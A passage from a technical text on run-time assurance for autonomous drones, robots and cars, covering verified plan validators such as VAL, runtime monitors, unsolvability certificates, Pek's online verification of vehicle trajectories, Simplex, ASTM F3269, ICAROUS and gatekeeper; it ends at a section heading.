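A reviewer can read the inspection robot's five plans before the robot leaves the workshop, but can't do the same for plans that a planner generates during operation. Engineers can instead put a plan validator between the planner and the executive, and certify the validator rather than the planner. The planner can then be as complicated as its designers like, and can even be a language model. If it returns a plan that doesn't work according to the planning model, the validator rejects the plan, and the fault causes a delay instead of a crash.

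### What the validator computes

*Classical planning* is the simplest standard version of the planner's task. A state is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, and every proposition outside the set is false. Each action *a* has propositions that must be true beforehand, pre⁺(*a*), and propositions that must be false, pre⁻(*a*). It makes the propositions in add(*a*) true and those in del(*a*) false. The drone can carry out *a* in state *S* if pre⁺(*a*) ⊆ *S* and pre⁻(*a*) ∩ *S* = ∅, and the next state is then

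γ(*S*, *a*) = (*S* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Nothing else changes the state. The validator follows the plan through these definitions from the initial state and tests the goal at the end:

```
validate(plan, state, goal):
    for each action in plan:
        if any precondition of action fails in state:
            reject, naming the action and the precondition
        state = (state - deleted propositions) + added propositions
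    if goal holds in state: accept
    else: reject
```

Many planners take models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Later versions of PDDL allow numbers, so the state can include the battery charge. Suppose the damaged drone has 30 watt-hours left, and its model has the correct figure for flying on five motors, 35 watt-hours per kilometre, and 4 watt-hours for the descent. The planner could propose landing at the gravel yard, a meadow or a disused quarry. The table shows the charge that the validator computes after each step.

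| Step | Gravel yard, 0.5 km | Meadow, 0.8 km | Quarry, 0.7 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stop_inspection` | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| `fly_to` | 12.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| `descend` | 8.5 | precondition fails | 1.5 |
| `stop_motors` | 8.5 | not reached | 1.5 |
| Verdict | valid | invalid at `descend` | valid |

The drone could reach the meadow, but it would arrive with 2 watt-hours and the descent needs 4. The quarry plan passes, but the quarry lies upwind and the model doesn't include wind. If the drone flies at 8 metres a second through the air against a wind of 2 metres a second, it covers only 6 metres of ground each second. The flight then takes a third longer and needs 32.7 watt-hours, so the battery runs out 57 metres short of the quarry.

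Proving the validator correct would not have prevented this crash, because its answer was correct for a model that left out the wind. The engineers could add the wind to the model or require an energy reserve. A rule that 5 watt-hours must remain after landing would rule out the quarry but still allow the yard, which the drone could reach even against the same wind.

If the planner and the validator read the same model file, a wrong figure in it causes errors in both. A separate team could write a more cautious model for the validator, but the planner would then waste time on plans that the validator rejects.

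### Finding a plan and checking one

Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*, as *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) notes. This means that a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it is as hard as any other problem that can be solved within that limit. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A planning problem with only forty yes-or-no propositions can have more than a trillion states.

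Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. For a plan of 50 actions, each with at most 20 preconditions and effects, the validator does about 1,000 simple operations. Engineers can cap its running time by rejecting any plan with more than 50 actions.

The time needed to check a plan is polynomial in the plan's length, but for some small problems even the shortest plan is very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, for example, takes more than a billion moves. This hardly matters for the drone, because an emergency landing takes only a few steps.

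The advantage shrinks when the plan has to do more than reach the goal. Regulators may want the drone to follow an approved procedure, such as warning air traffic control before it leaves its corridor. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) can express such a procedure using compound tasks, such as "land in an emergency", and methods that break each one down into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. A plan is then correct only if it is executable and results from breaking down the original task with these methods.

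Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking a hierarchical task network (HTN) plan is NP-complete, even for very simple hierarchical problems. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, although checking a proposed solution is quick. The problem stays NP-complete even when the sequence of actions is already known to be executable, so the difficulty lies in matching the actions to the tasks.

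Suppose the drone carries out several procedures at once, and many of them include the step `transmit`. The validator must determine which `transmit` in the plan belongs to which procedure. If 20 steps could each belong to either of two procedures, there are more than a million ways to assign them. Good algorithms often avoid trying them all, but *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even when the tasks form only independent chains.

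Requiring every method to fix the complete order of its subtasks would bring the check back to polynomial time, but it would stop the drone from interleaving procedures. Alternatively, the planner could submit a record with the plan that lists which method it applied to each task and where each action came from. The validator would then only have to confirm each entry. The planner already has this information from building the plan.

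Planning with these networks remains hard. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists restricted versions in which deciding whether a plan exists ranges from NP-complete to EXPSPACE-complete. The hardest of these can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. So a designer can use an expressive plan formalism and still check plans with little computation, provided the planner supplies more than a list of actions.

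### VAL and plans that take time

The best-known plan validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox built for the third International Planning Competition. It checked several thousand plans from the competing planners (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004).

VAL also handles actions that take time. Such an action has conditions for its start and its end and, like a PLEXIL node, it can have an invariant that must hold in between. If the state changes only at separate moments, VAL can check the invariant after each change. If a quantity such as battery charge changes continuously, it needs some mathematics. Howey and colleagues give this invariant as an example:

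*t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for 0 < *t* < 3

At *t* = 0 the left side is 1, and at *t* = 3 it is 73, so a check of the end points would pass. But the left side is negative from about *t* = 0.34 to *t* = 1.31; at *t* = 1, for example, it is −1. A battery that followed such a curve would fail mid-flight. VAL therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero.

The checker also has to solve differential equations, because the model specifies rates of change, and one rate can depend on another changing quantity. Howey and colleagues prove that every quantity is a polynomial function of time if the rates use only ordinary arithmetic without dividing by a changing quantity, and no quantity's rate depends on that same quantity, directly or indirectly. A real battery may break the last condition, because its voltage falls as it empties, which makes the motors draw more current and empty it faster. VAL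 can handle some exponential functions, and its developers were experimenting with approximate numerical solutions for other cases. A certifier would need to know how large the approximation error can be.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) applies VAL to plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2. The lander worked close to the limits of its solar and battery power, and the model grew to nearly 70 actions. In one example, a human operator planned to photograph a rock with a microscope. VAL reported that the microscope was not focused and the arm was not at the rock, and proposed an action to fix each problem. Such a report is more useful than a bare rejection, and an on-board planner could use it too. Beagle 2 never made contact after it arrived on Mars in December 2003, so these plans were never tested there.

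PDDL+, which is more expressive than PDDL, can describe processes and events that the machine doesn't control, so an engineer could model the wind that kept the drone from the quarry. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) defines the language's meaning through hybrid automata, which are state machines that combine sudden changes with continuous ones. King's College London's page on VAL lists PDDL+ as a language VAL supports. But each such feature makes the validator bigger, and a validator is easier to certify than a planner only while it stays small.

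### Validators with a proof

VAL is a program in C++ with many optimisations for speed, so it is hard to see by inspection whether it follows the definition of a valid plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, separated the two. They wrote the definition in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, wrote an efficient validator separately, and proved that the validator matches the definition:

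check_plan(*P*, π) = accept ⟺ well_formed(*P*) ∧ valid_plan(*P*, π)

The validator accepts plan π for problem *P* if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The "only if" direction matters most for safety because it rules out wrong approvals. The "if" direction means that the validator never rejects a valid plan for a well-formed problem, which matters when a drone has little time to look for another.

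A certifier still has to judge whether the definition of a valid plan is right, but that definition takes only 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL and 163 in INVAL, a Lisp validator whose author aimed for clarity. The comparison is rough because the three programs support different features. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved some facts that should follow from a sensible definition, for instance that carrying out a plan never produces a state with undeclared propositions or objects of the wrong type.

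The proof connects the definition to the program in two stages. The first replaces each mathematical condition with an algorithm that still works on abstract sets, and the second replaces the sets with efficient search trees. Isabelle then generates a program in Standard ML. The programs that read the input files and display the verdict are not proved correct, so a mistake there could still make the validator check the wrong plan.

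Abdulaziz and Lammich compared the three validators on plans for past competition problems. The verified validator needed less than 0.05 seconds for every plan in 23 of the 27 groups of problems. Its slowest check took 5 seconds, in a group where VAL never took longer than 0.63 seconds. But VAL crashed on 13 of the 50 plans in that group, so its maximum may leave out the hardest ones. INVAL was much slower than both. The verified validator's speed is good for verified software, which often runs far more slowly than ordinary code.

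VAL crashed on 111 competition problems. A drone can treat a crash as a rejection, but Abdulaziz and Lammich also found an error that could lead VAL to approve a wrong plan. VAL treated the facts `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)` as the same, probably because both become `POAOB` without the spaces. If a drone's validator did this with numbers, "site 11, strip 2 is clear" would also count as "site 1, strip 12 is clear". VAL could also reject a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions, and INVAL could run forever on models with circular type definitions.

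None of those three errors had shown up on the competition problems, even though VAL had checked thousands of plans. The errors are strong evidence for proving a validator correct rather than relying on tests, because people use validators to gain confidence in other programs. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the errors to the developers and later published their proofs in *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020), where anyone can re-run them.

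Actions with durations took longer to cover, partly because planning researchers disagreed about exactly what they mean. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) simplified the standard definition and proved a validator correct against it. The simplified definition splits each action into an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end and an invariant. Two changes may happen at the same moment only if neither affects the other's preconditions or undoes the other's effects.

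The verified validator uses exact fractions for time. VAL requires the user to set a minimum gap between changes such as the end of a flight and the start of a descent. With a gap of one second, VAL would reject a plan that starts the descent half a second after the flight ends, even if the plan is valid. The two validators agreed on every plan for problems from the 2014 competition. The verified one was always slower but never took more than a second.

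The definition remains the weak point, and durations make it easier to get wrong. For an action that starts at *t* and lasts *d*, the invariant has to hold right up to *t* + *d*. If the definition left out the interval between the action's end and the last event before it, a validator could be proved correct against that definition and still never check whether the yard stays clear during a descent in which nothing else happens.

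Neither validator is ready for use in flight. Standard ML normally relies on a garbage collector, which raises the same questions about memory and timing as a Java agent interpreter, and neither proof bounds the running time. The proofs could serve as evidence under DO-333, alongside the usual evidence about the compiler. A validator for classical plans is small enough that a team could probably rewrite it in SPARK, with fixed-size arrays and a limit on plan length.

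### Plans that carry their own proof

Hill and colleagues combine the plan and the evidence for it. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, they treat a plan as a function whose type specifies what must hold before the plan and what will hold after it. For the drone, this could be

{at(chimney), clear(yard)} *plan* {landed(yard), clear(yard)}

A type checker then checks the plan too, because the function has the right type only if every step's preconditions follow from what came before. Hill and colleagues call their system a resource logic, in which an action uses up the facts it makes false, so the proof can't rely on `at(chimney)` after the drone has left. They used Agda, a programming language and proof assistant, to prove that the logic agrees with the usual meaning of plans, and wrote a library that automatically translates a planner's output into Agda proofs.

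For classical plans, this seems to add little to a verified validator. The steps already contain all the information the check needs, and the drone would have to carry Agda's type checker, a much bigger program than the validation loop above. The idea is more attractive for hierarchical plans, because the planner's working contains information that the validator would otherwise have to search for, and a proof is a systematic way to pass on that information.

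### RVPLAN: monitoring the planner's assumptions

A validator checks the plan once, against the information the drone has at that moment. If a lorry drives into the yard a minute later, the result is out of date. In *RVPLAN*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) generate runtime monitors from the planner's model to detect such changes.

Their example is a rover that inspects two tanks of radioactive material on a grid of three by three cells, one of which has high radiation. The planner returns five actions: drive right, inspect the first tank, drive down twice and inspect the second. The model requires that the next cell is empty and free of radiation each time the rover moves. For the first move, from cell *c*₀ to *c*₁, part of the monitored property is

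H(right(*r*, *c*₀, *c*₁) → ⊖(¬empty(*c*₁)⁻ S empty(*c*₁)⁺))

H means "at every moment so far", ⊖ means "in the previous step" and S means "since". The superscript + stands for observing that something is true, and − for observing that it is false. The formula requires that whenever the rover makes this move, it has already observed that *c*₁ was empty and has not observed otherwise since. RVPLAN adds a similar clause for each precondition. If the executive notifies the monitor before turning the wheels, detecting a violation can stop the rover from driving into an obstacle.

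RVPLAN can build the monitor from a particular plan, with the actual cells filled in, or from the list of possible actions, with variables in place of the cells. In Ferrando and Cardoso's tests, writing the formulas took less than a tenth of a second either way. Building the monitor was faster from the plan when the plan had fewer than about 70 actions, and faster from the list for longer plans, because the time to build from the list doesn't depend on the plan. The monitor built from the list also processed events faster. Ferrando and Cardoso suggest starting with the plan's monitor and switching to the one built from the list once it is ready.

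For a certified system, the general monitor's bigger advantage is that engineers can build it and a certifier can examine it before the flight, whereas a monitor for a particular plan is another program that nobody has seen before.

The evaluation measured speed only. It used the small rover example and didn't test how often the monitors catch real failures or raise false alarms. The formulas themselves have some gaps:

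- An old observation counts as much as a fresh one. If the drone's camera saw an empty yard three minutes ago and has been looking elsewhere since, the formula still holds.
- RVPLAN doesn't monitor effects. Ferrando and Cardoso's reason is that most effects are also preconditions of the next action. But in their own plan, no later action requires that a tank has been inspected, so the monitor checks the driving and would miss an inspection that failed. Inspecting the tanks was the whole goal.
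- It checks preconditions only when an action starts. On the way to the quarry, the drone has enough charge when it sets off, and it falls before the descent starts.

*Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (2022) uses the term *silent mission failure* for cases like the missed inspection, in which the user believes the robot reached its goals although the plan's assumptions had failed. An energy monitor would have detected the problem with the quarry flight after 100 metres, when the drone would have used 4.7 watt-hours instead of the predicted 3.5 and the yard was still within reach.

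Ferrando and Cardoso's 2022 design does not include a response to violations. A workshop version, *RVPLAN* (2021), had used the monitor's reports to update the model of the environment and start replanning. They returned to the question in *Runtime Monitoring of Action Specifications for Replanning in Classical Planning* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), which uses monitors to decide when to change the action descriptions themselves.

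Letting a program update the model during operation would help a drone that measures its energy use at 47 watt-hours per kilometre instead of 35, but it also means the program edits the model that the validator relies on after the certifier has examined it. A reasonable compromise would be to let the program change the model only in the cautious direction. Raising the energy figure can only make the validator reject more plans, so it can't introduce a wrong approval. Lowering it could, so that change should wait until engineers have looked at the data.

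### When no valid plan arrives in time

At 35 watt-hours per kilometre and 8 metres a second, the damaged drone uses about 0.28 watt-hours every second. If hovering takes the same power, the yard plan's spare 8.5 watt-hours last for 30 seconds. If planning takes longer, the drone will no longer be able to reach the plan's destination. The quarry plan has only 1.5 watt-hours to spare, so it is out of date after five seconds. The validator should therefore check each plan against the charge the drone will have when it starts to move, rather than the charge when planning began.

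The executive also needs a rule for the deadline. It could save the best plan that the validator has accepted so far and start it when time runs out. If there is no valid plan by then, the drone has to start its fallback, or it will hover until its battery is empty. The drone can also plan for a motor failure before it happens. During the inspection, the planner could keep computing plans for landing with five motors from the drone's current position, and the validator could check them.

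A planner may also stop early and report that no plan exists. That result can't be taken on trust, since *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* describes a planner that wrongly reported that there were no plans of certain lengths. A validator can't check this result because there is no plan to validate, so the planner would have to produce a different kind of evidence.

One kind of proof that no plan can reach the goal is a set of states that contains the present state but no goal state, and no action leads out of it. An example is the set of all states in which a drone is in the air with less than 4 watt-hours of charge. No action adds charge, and a powered descent needs 4 watt-hours, so the drone can't leave this set and can't land under power. A small program can check this argument without searching for plans.

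If every unsolvable classical planning problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly any computer scientist believes. In practice, though, many problems do have manageable certificates. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), the planner records its reasoning as inequalities over yes-or-no variables, and a formally verified checker, VeriPB, can confirm that no plan exists or that the one found is optimal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) handles actions with durations. A verified program translates the problem for an unverified model checker, and another verified program checks the model checker's certificate.

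A proof that no plan exists makes little difference to a drone with 30 seconds left, because it has to start its fallback even if the planner has merely failed to find a plan. But the proof could matter when the drone has to break a rule. A designer might allow it to cross its geofence only if no plan keeps it inside without endangering people. A timeout is weak grounds for crossing, because a drone with a slow planner would then cross more often than one with a fast planner. A certificate would show that the drone had no permitted alternative in its model, and investigators could recheck the certificate after an accident.

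The proofs seem most useful before take-off, when hours of computing time are available. Engineers could divide the inspection route into small cells and, for each cell and battery level, search for a plan to land on five motors or a proof that none exists. They could then move the route away from places where no such plan exists, or add landing sites nearby.

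## Checking each trajectory, with a safe manoeuvre in reserve

The drone's fallback has to work from wherever the drone is when it runs out of time to plan. Self-driving cars face this problem several times a second because the traffic around them keeps changing. One solution is to accept a new plan only if a verified manoeuvre can follow it and bring the car to safety. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the manoeuvre verified for the previous plan.

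Pek developed this method in a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), and tested it on a BMW. The plans it checks are *trajectories*, which give the car's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. Althoff and Dolan had already tried such checks in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that the checks should run on board because every traffic situation is different and engineers could never verify them all beforehand.

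### Everywhere that others could lawfully go

Nobody can predict exactly what other drivers will do, so Pek's program computes a set of places instead. It starts with every position and speed that the measurements allow for a road user, and works out everywhere that road user could physically get to. Then it removes the places that the road user could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by speeding or driving in a lane meant for the opposite direction. What remains is the occupancy set *O*(*t*). A trajectory *x*(*t*) passes if the ground that the car covers never overlaps with this set:

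occ(*x*(*t*)) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅

Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s where the speed limit is 18 m/s. It can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². The table shows how far along the road it could be.

| After | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Longest if it may speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11.0 m | 16.5 m | 16.5 m |
| 2 s | 14.1 m | 34.5 m | 36.0 m |
| 4 s | 14.1 m | 70.5 m | 84.0 m |

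The other car's possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second and 56 metres after four seconds. If that car may also change lanes, few trajectories lasting several seconds could avoid all of its possible positions. Pek therefore verifies only the beginning of the planned trajectory and requires a safe manoeuvre to be available at the end of that part.

Computing the exact set for a vehicle takes too long, so the program computes a slightly larger one that is certain to contain it. Leaving out a traffic rule also makes the set larger. Both simplifications make the car more cautious but don't weaken the proof.

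### What happens in one cycle

In each planning cycle, the program goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the occupancy sets of all the road users nearby.
2. It computes *invariably safe* states, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Examples are standing still in a permitted place and following another vehicle at a safe distance. According to Pek and Althoff, the time needed to compute a slightly reduced version of this set grows only in proportion to the number of road users.
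3. It finds the last invariably safe state on the planned trajectory. The time until the car gets there is the *time-to-react*.
4. It looks for a *fail-safe trajectory* that starts at that point, avoids every occupancy set and ends in an invariably safe state. The car may brake or swerve.
5. If it finds one before the planned trajectory is due to start, it stores the safe part of the plan and the fail-safe trajectory in memory. Otherwise, the memory keeps its old contents.

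The car follows only what is in the memory. For step 4, Pek splits the manoeuvre into motion along the road and motion across it, and treats each as a convex optimisation problem. In such a problem, any local optimum is also the best solution overall, so a solver can find it quickly. The two motions are sometimes incompatible, and the program then rejects the plan.

Missing a deadline in these steps is less critical than missing the 10-millisecond deadline of a flight control loop. If the solver takes too long, the new trajectory isn't stored in memory and the car follows the old one. The team therefore needs the solver's worst-case running time only to show that the car won't brake too often, not to show that it is safe. Pek measured averages of 20.1 milliseconds for the prediction and 16.1 milliseconds for the fail-safe planner. Together they would fit into the 50 milliseconds available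 to a car that replans 20 times a second, a rate Pek mentions as a target for such methods.

### Forty metres from an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. Its planner hasn't detected the obstacle and always proposes to carry on. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The car covers 10 metres in each half-second planning cycle.

| Distance to the obstacle | Needed: one cycle, then braking | Result |
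|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 + 25 = 35 m | accepted |
| 30 m | 10 + 25 = 35 m | refused, so the car brakes |

When the check rejects the second plan, the car already has a braking manoeuvre that starts exactly at its current position, because the program computed it as part of accepting the first plan. The car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle, so the planner's two errors cause no harm.

The result depends on how hard the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop but has 30, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. If the model had used 6 m/s², the check would have rejected the plan at 40 metres and the car would have stopped with 6.7 metres to spare.

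### The proof by induction

Pek proves that the car stays safe in every cycle. The proof amounts to showing that the memory always holds a trajectory that avoids every occupancy set and ends in an invariably safe state.

This is true at the start, because the car is parked somewhere safe and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose it's true in one cycle. If the program verifies a new plan, it stores a trajectory with the same two properties. If not, the old trajectory remains valid, because its occupancy sets already allowed for everything other road users could lawfully do before it ends. Once the car reaches the end, it can remain safe by the definition of an invariably safe state. The statement is therefore true in the next cycle and all later ones.

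Pek's wording of this step has a small gap. Pek says the previous fail-safe trajectory exists because the previous verification succeeded, but that verification failed if the program has just refused two plans in a row. In that case the car is still following an older fail-safe trajectory, so stating the claim about what is in memory closes the gap.

The proof never mentions how the planner works, and the planner may even be malicious. It does rely on several other premises:

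- The map is correct, and the error ranges of the measurements contain the true positions and speeds of other road users.
- Other road users obey the rules in the prediction and can't accelerate, brake or turn harder than it assumes.
- The car can follow the stored trajectory, which depends on its tyres, brakes and steering.
- The final states really are safe to stay in.
- The checking program is correct, and the memory and the controller keep working if everything else fails.

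Most of these belong to the environment model, so they need their own evidence. Pek argues that only the safety layer would need certification under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, and that developers could then change the planner whenever they liked. This would be a great advantage, but the safety layer is a substantial program. The prototype was written in C++ and Python, and Pek lists a version that meets the standard's highest grade, ASIL D, as future work.

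### Tests with a bad planner

Over two days in August 2018, Pek ran 127 experiments on a closed test track near Munich. The obstacles were foam dummies and simulated vehicles, because having other people on the track would have been too dangerous. For some tests, he wrote a deliberately bad planner that made the car weave at random speeds. In one test, it accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres a second towards a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds, and the BMW stopped just in front of the foam car.

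In another test, a simulated car cut in 54 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW braked too. When Pek repeated the test with a gap of 45 metres and allowed the BMW to use the hard shoulder, it swerved onto the shoulder instead. Swerving can start later than braking at these speeds, so having the shoulder available let the BMW follow its original plan for longer. The hardest swerve, around a simulated pedestrian, reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s².

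For denser traffic, Pek recorded real situations in and around Munich and computed afterwards what the car would have done. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the program kept the car out of the junction until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn. Even with a planner that ignored all other road users, the car completed the turn safely, although it braked at up to 6 m/s². But recorded traffic can't react to the car, so these experiments provide little evidence of how human drivers would respond to such braking.

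Pek also applied invariably safe sets to a program that had learned to change lanes by trial and error. In ten simulated motorway drives of over eight minutes each, the program crashed in nine when it could choose any action and in none when it could choose only actions that passed the check. This is the most persuasive result for anyone hoping to use learned planners, because the program itself didn't have to become more trustworthy.

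### How often the car would brake for nothing

A car that stayed parked would satisfy the proof, so it matters how often the program refuses a trajectory. To measure this, Pek drove a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim in commuter traffic. No automated planner was available, so the program checked the trajectory the car would follow if the human driver held the current controls steady for six seconds. On the drive with the most refusals, which took 21 minutes, it accepted 6,056 of 6,157 trajectories, or 98.4 per cent. Pek examined the other 101 by hand.

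| Cause of the refusal | Number | Pek's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | justified |
| Measurements were very uncertain | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian stepped into the lane | 3 | justified |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| The solver failed for no clear reason | 14 | unjustified |
| A vehicle turned off the mapped road | 7 | unjustified |

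By this count, 53 per cent of the refusals were unjustified. The figure rises to 71 per cent if it includes the 18 refusals for uncertain measurements, as it arguably should, because poor measurements don't make a road dangerous. The refusals also came in clusters. All seven in the last row happened because one vehicle entered a car park and the program could no longer tell where that vehicle might go. Those refusals would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres a second in under two seconds, and a passenger would have seen no reason for it.

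Most of these causes look fixable. The prediction can include right-of-way rules, although Pek notes that they depend on what each driver intends to do. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse model that quickly gives a cautious answer, then refine the model while computing time remains. A plan that fails the coarse check may pass a finer one. But each refinement adds code and assumptions that a certifier has to examine, so a less cautious car will usually need more evidence.

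Passengers may not mind the interventions much. In a driving simulator, 31 people compared an ordinary adaptive cruise control with one that Pek's method supervised. They felt significantly safer with the supervised version in four of five scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. Some of the improvement may have come from information about vehicles cutting in, which only the supervised version received.

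### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early form of run-time assurance, the *Simplex architecture*. In this design, decision logic switches from a complicated controller to a simple, verified one when necessary to keep the system safe. In advance, engineers work out the *recoverable region*, the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The decision logic switches before the system leaves that region.

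For the car and the stationary obstacle, the simple controller is full braking. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *a* the braking rate and *T* the length of a cycle, the complicated controller may stay in charge for another cycle as long as

*d* − *vT* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

At 40 metres the rule gives 30 ≥ 25, which is true, and at 30 metres it gives 20 ≥ 25, which is false, so it makes the same decisions as the trajectory check. In real traffic, the recoverable region changes whenever another vehicle moves, so engineers can't compute it beforehand. Pek's method computes as much of that region as it needs during the drive, which is why its trusted part is much larger than a single inequality.

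The standards body ASTM International turned this kind of design into a standard for aviation, F3269. The first edition, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition, F3269-21, extended it to aircraft systems in general. ASTM reviews its standards every five years, so an applicant should check whether a newer edition has come out. The standard describes an architecture with these parts:

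- The *complex function* is the part that engineers can't assure by conventional means, such as a planner or a neural network.
- The *input manager* collects data from the sensors and checks it before the trusted parts use it.
- The *safety monitor* decides whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
- One or more *recovery functions* can bring the aircraft back to a safe state.
- The *switch* determines whether the complex function or a recovery function controls the aircraft.

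The stop in Safe-ROS, the inspection robot's safety system, fits this pattern, and so does Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground. F3269 specifies which parts to build and what to show about them, but engineers still have to find the limits and prove that recovery works from anywhere inside those limits.

### ICAROUS in flight

NASA's ICAROUS applies a similar division of labour to drones. Balachandran and colleagues divide the system into monitors that detect conflicts, resolvers that compute a way out of them, mission software, and a decision-maker written as state machines in PLEXIL. While a conflict lasts, the decision-maker ignores the mission software.

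NASA proved many of the core algorithms correct with a proof assistant. One of them tests whether the drone is inside a geofence by drawing a line from its position and counting how often the line crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd. Another, DAIDALUS, finds the directions, speeds and heights that keep the drone clear of other aircraft.

For each conflict, a monitor reports how serious it is, how soon it will happen and when the point of no return comes. It may also propose a simple manoeuvre that is certain to avoid that conflict. But the manoeuvre ignores future conflicts and may not resolve a different kind of conflict at the same time. For example, a right turn away from an aircraft could take the drone towards a geofence. The resolvers can handle several conflicts together, using general path-planning methods.

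In a test at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team planned a route through two road junctions that it had marked as no-fly zones, and ICAROUS flew around both. In another test, ICAROUS avoided a second vehicle that stayed on the ground, treating it as the centre of a cylinder 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high. These flights show that the parts work together on a real drone, but they involved few obstacles at a time.

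ICAROUS computes a resolution only after a monitor predicts a conflict, whereas Pek's car doesn't proceed until it has computed a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. This difference matters most when something fails that no monitor covers. In the version of ICAROUS that Balachandran and colleagues describe, monitoring the battery and ending a flight safely were still future work, and the drone with a failed motor needs both.

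### Evidence from the planner

Pek's safety layer has to find a fail-safe trajectory as well as check one, so it contains its own planner. *Certified Control*, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives more of this work to the untrusted software. The main controller submits each action with a certificate containing evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence isn't good enough.

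The main purpose is to avoid trusting the controller's interpretation of its sensors. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller can select laser readings spread across the lane. The monitor confirms that they are genuine, that no gap between them could hide an obstacle, and that they all lie beyond the car's stopping distance. The monitor doesn't have to recognise cars or pedestrians. If the controller has overlooked a lorry, it can't find suitable readings from behind the lorry. This takes the idea of planners that submit proofs with their plans and extends it to perception, where it's probably needed more. The monitor would still miss an obstacle that the laser can't detect, such as a sheet of glass.

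*gatekeeper*, by Devansh Agrawal, Ruichang Chen and Dimitra Panagou (2024), is closer to Pek's method but simpler. It simulates following the planner's trajectory for a time *T*ₛ and then switching to a backup controller. The combined trajectory is valid if it stays within the space known to be safe and ends in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. gatekeeper commits to the valid trajectory with the latest switch. If it finds none, it keeps the one it committed to earlier, so the same inductive proof applies.

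With the obstacle 40 metres away, the latest possible switch is after (40 − 25) / 20 = 0.75 seconds. Because gatekeeper can choose any switching time, it could let the car drive on until it was 25 metres from the obstacle, whereas a check in whole cycles makes it brake at 30. The extra 5 metres give the planner more room but leave no margin for a wet road. For its fallback, gatekeeper only simulates a fixed controller, so it needs no optimiser and is easier to verify, but it may miss a swerve that would have allowed the original plan to go ahead. The researchers tested it on a simulated firefighting aircraft and a real quadcopter.

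Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, apply the idea to robots that must stop within a few centimetres of a target in a narrow space. Their verifier accepts a plan only if the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, it can brake safely along the way, and every place where it might come to rest lies inside the goal:

*S*_stop ⊆ *G*

Suppose the goal is a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres. The robot aims for a point 2 centimetres from the centre, and its errors could put it up to 4 centimetres from where it aims. It could then stop 6 centimetres from the centre, so the verifier rejects the plan. Moving the target point at least 1 centimetre towards the centre would keep the robot within the goal. If the errors could reach 6 centimetres, no shift would help. Zheng and colleagues compute which shifts could work, change the end of the plan and send the whole plan back to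 the verifier, since the robot might hit something on the new path.

In tests on models of real floor plans, their planner produced a certified plan for 61 of 139 tasks within 15 seconds, compared with 44 for a simpler version. The best of the other planners found a route for 119 tasks, but only 13 of its routes could be certified. A planner that finds routes for most tasks may therefore produce few that can be verified. Like Pek's guarantee, theirs depends on stated assumptions, including that the robot's picture of the world includes all the space that obstacles occupy.

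The problem is easier for a robot that is standing still, because it can stay where it is. In *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*, Long, Su and colleagues (2026) check the complete path of a humanoid robot's arm on a simplified model and reject an unsafe path before the arm moves.

### Wrong sensors and reckless drivers

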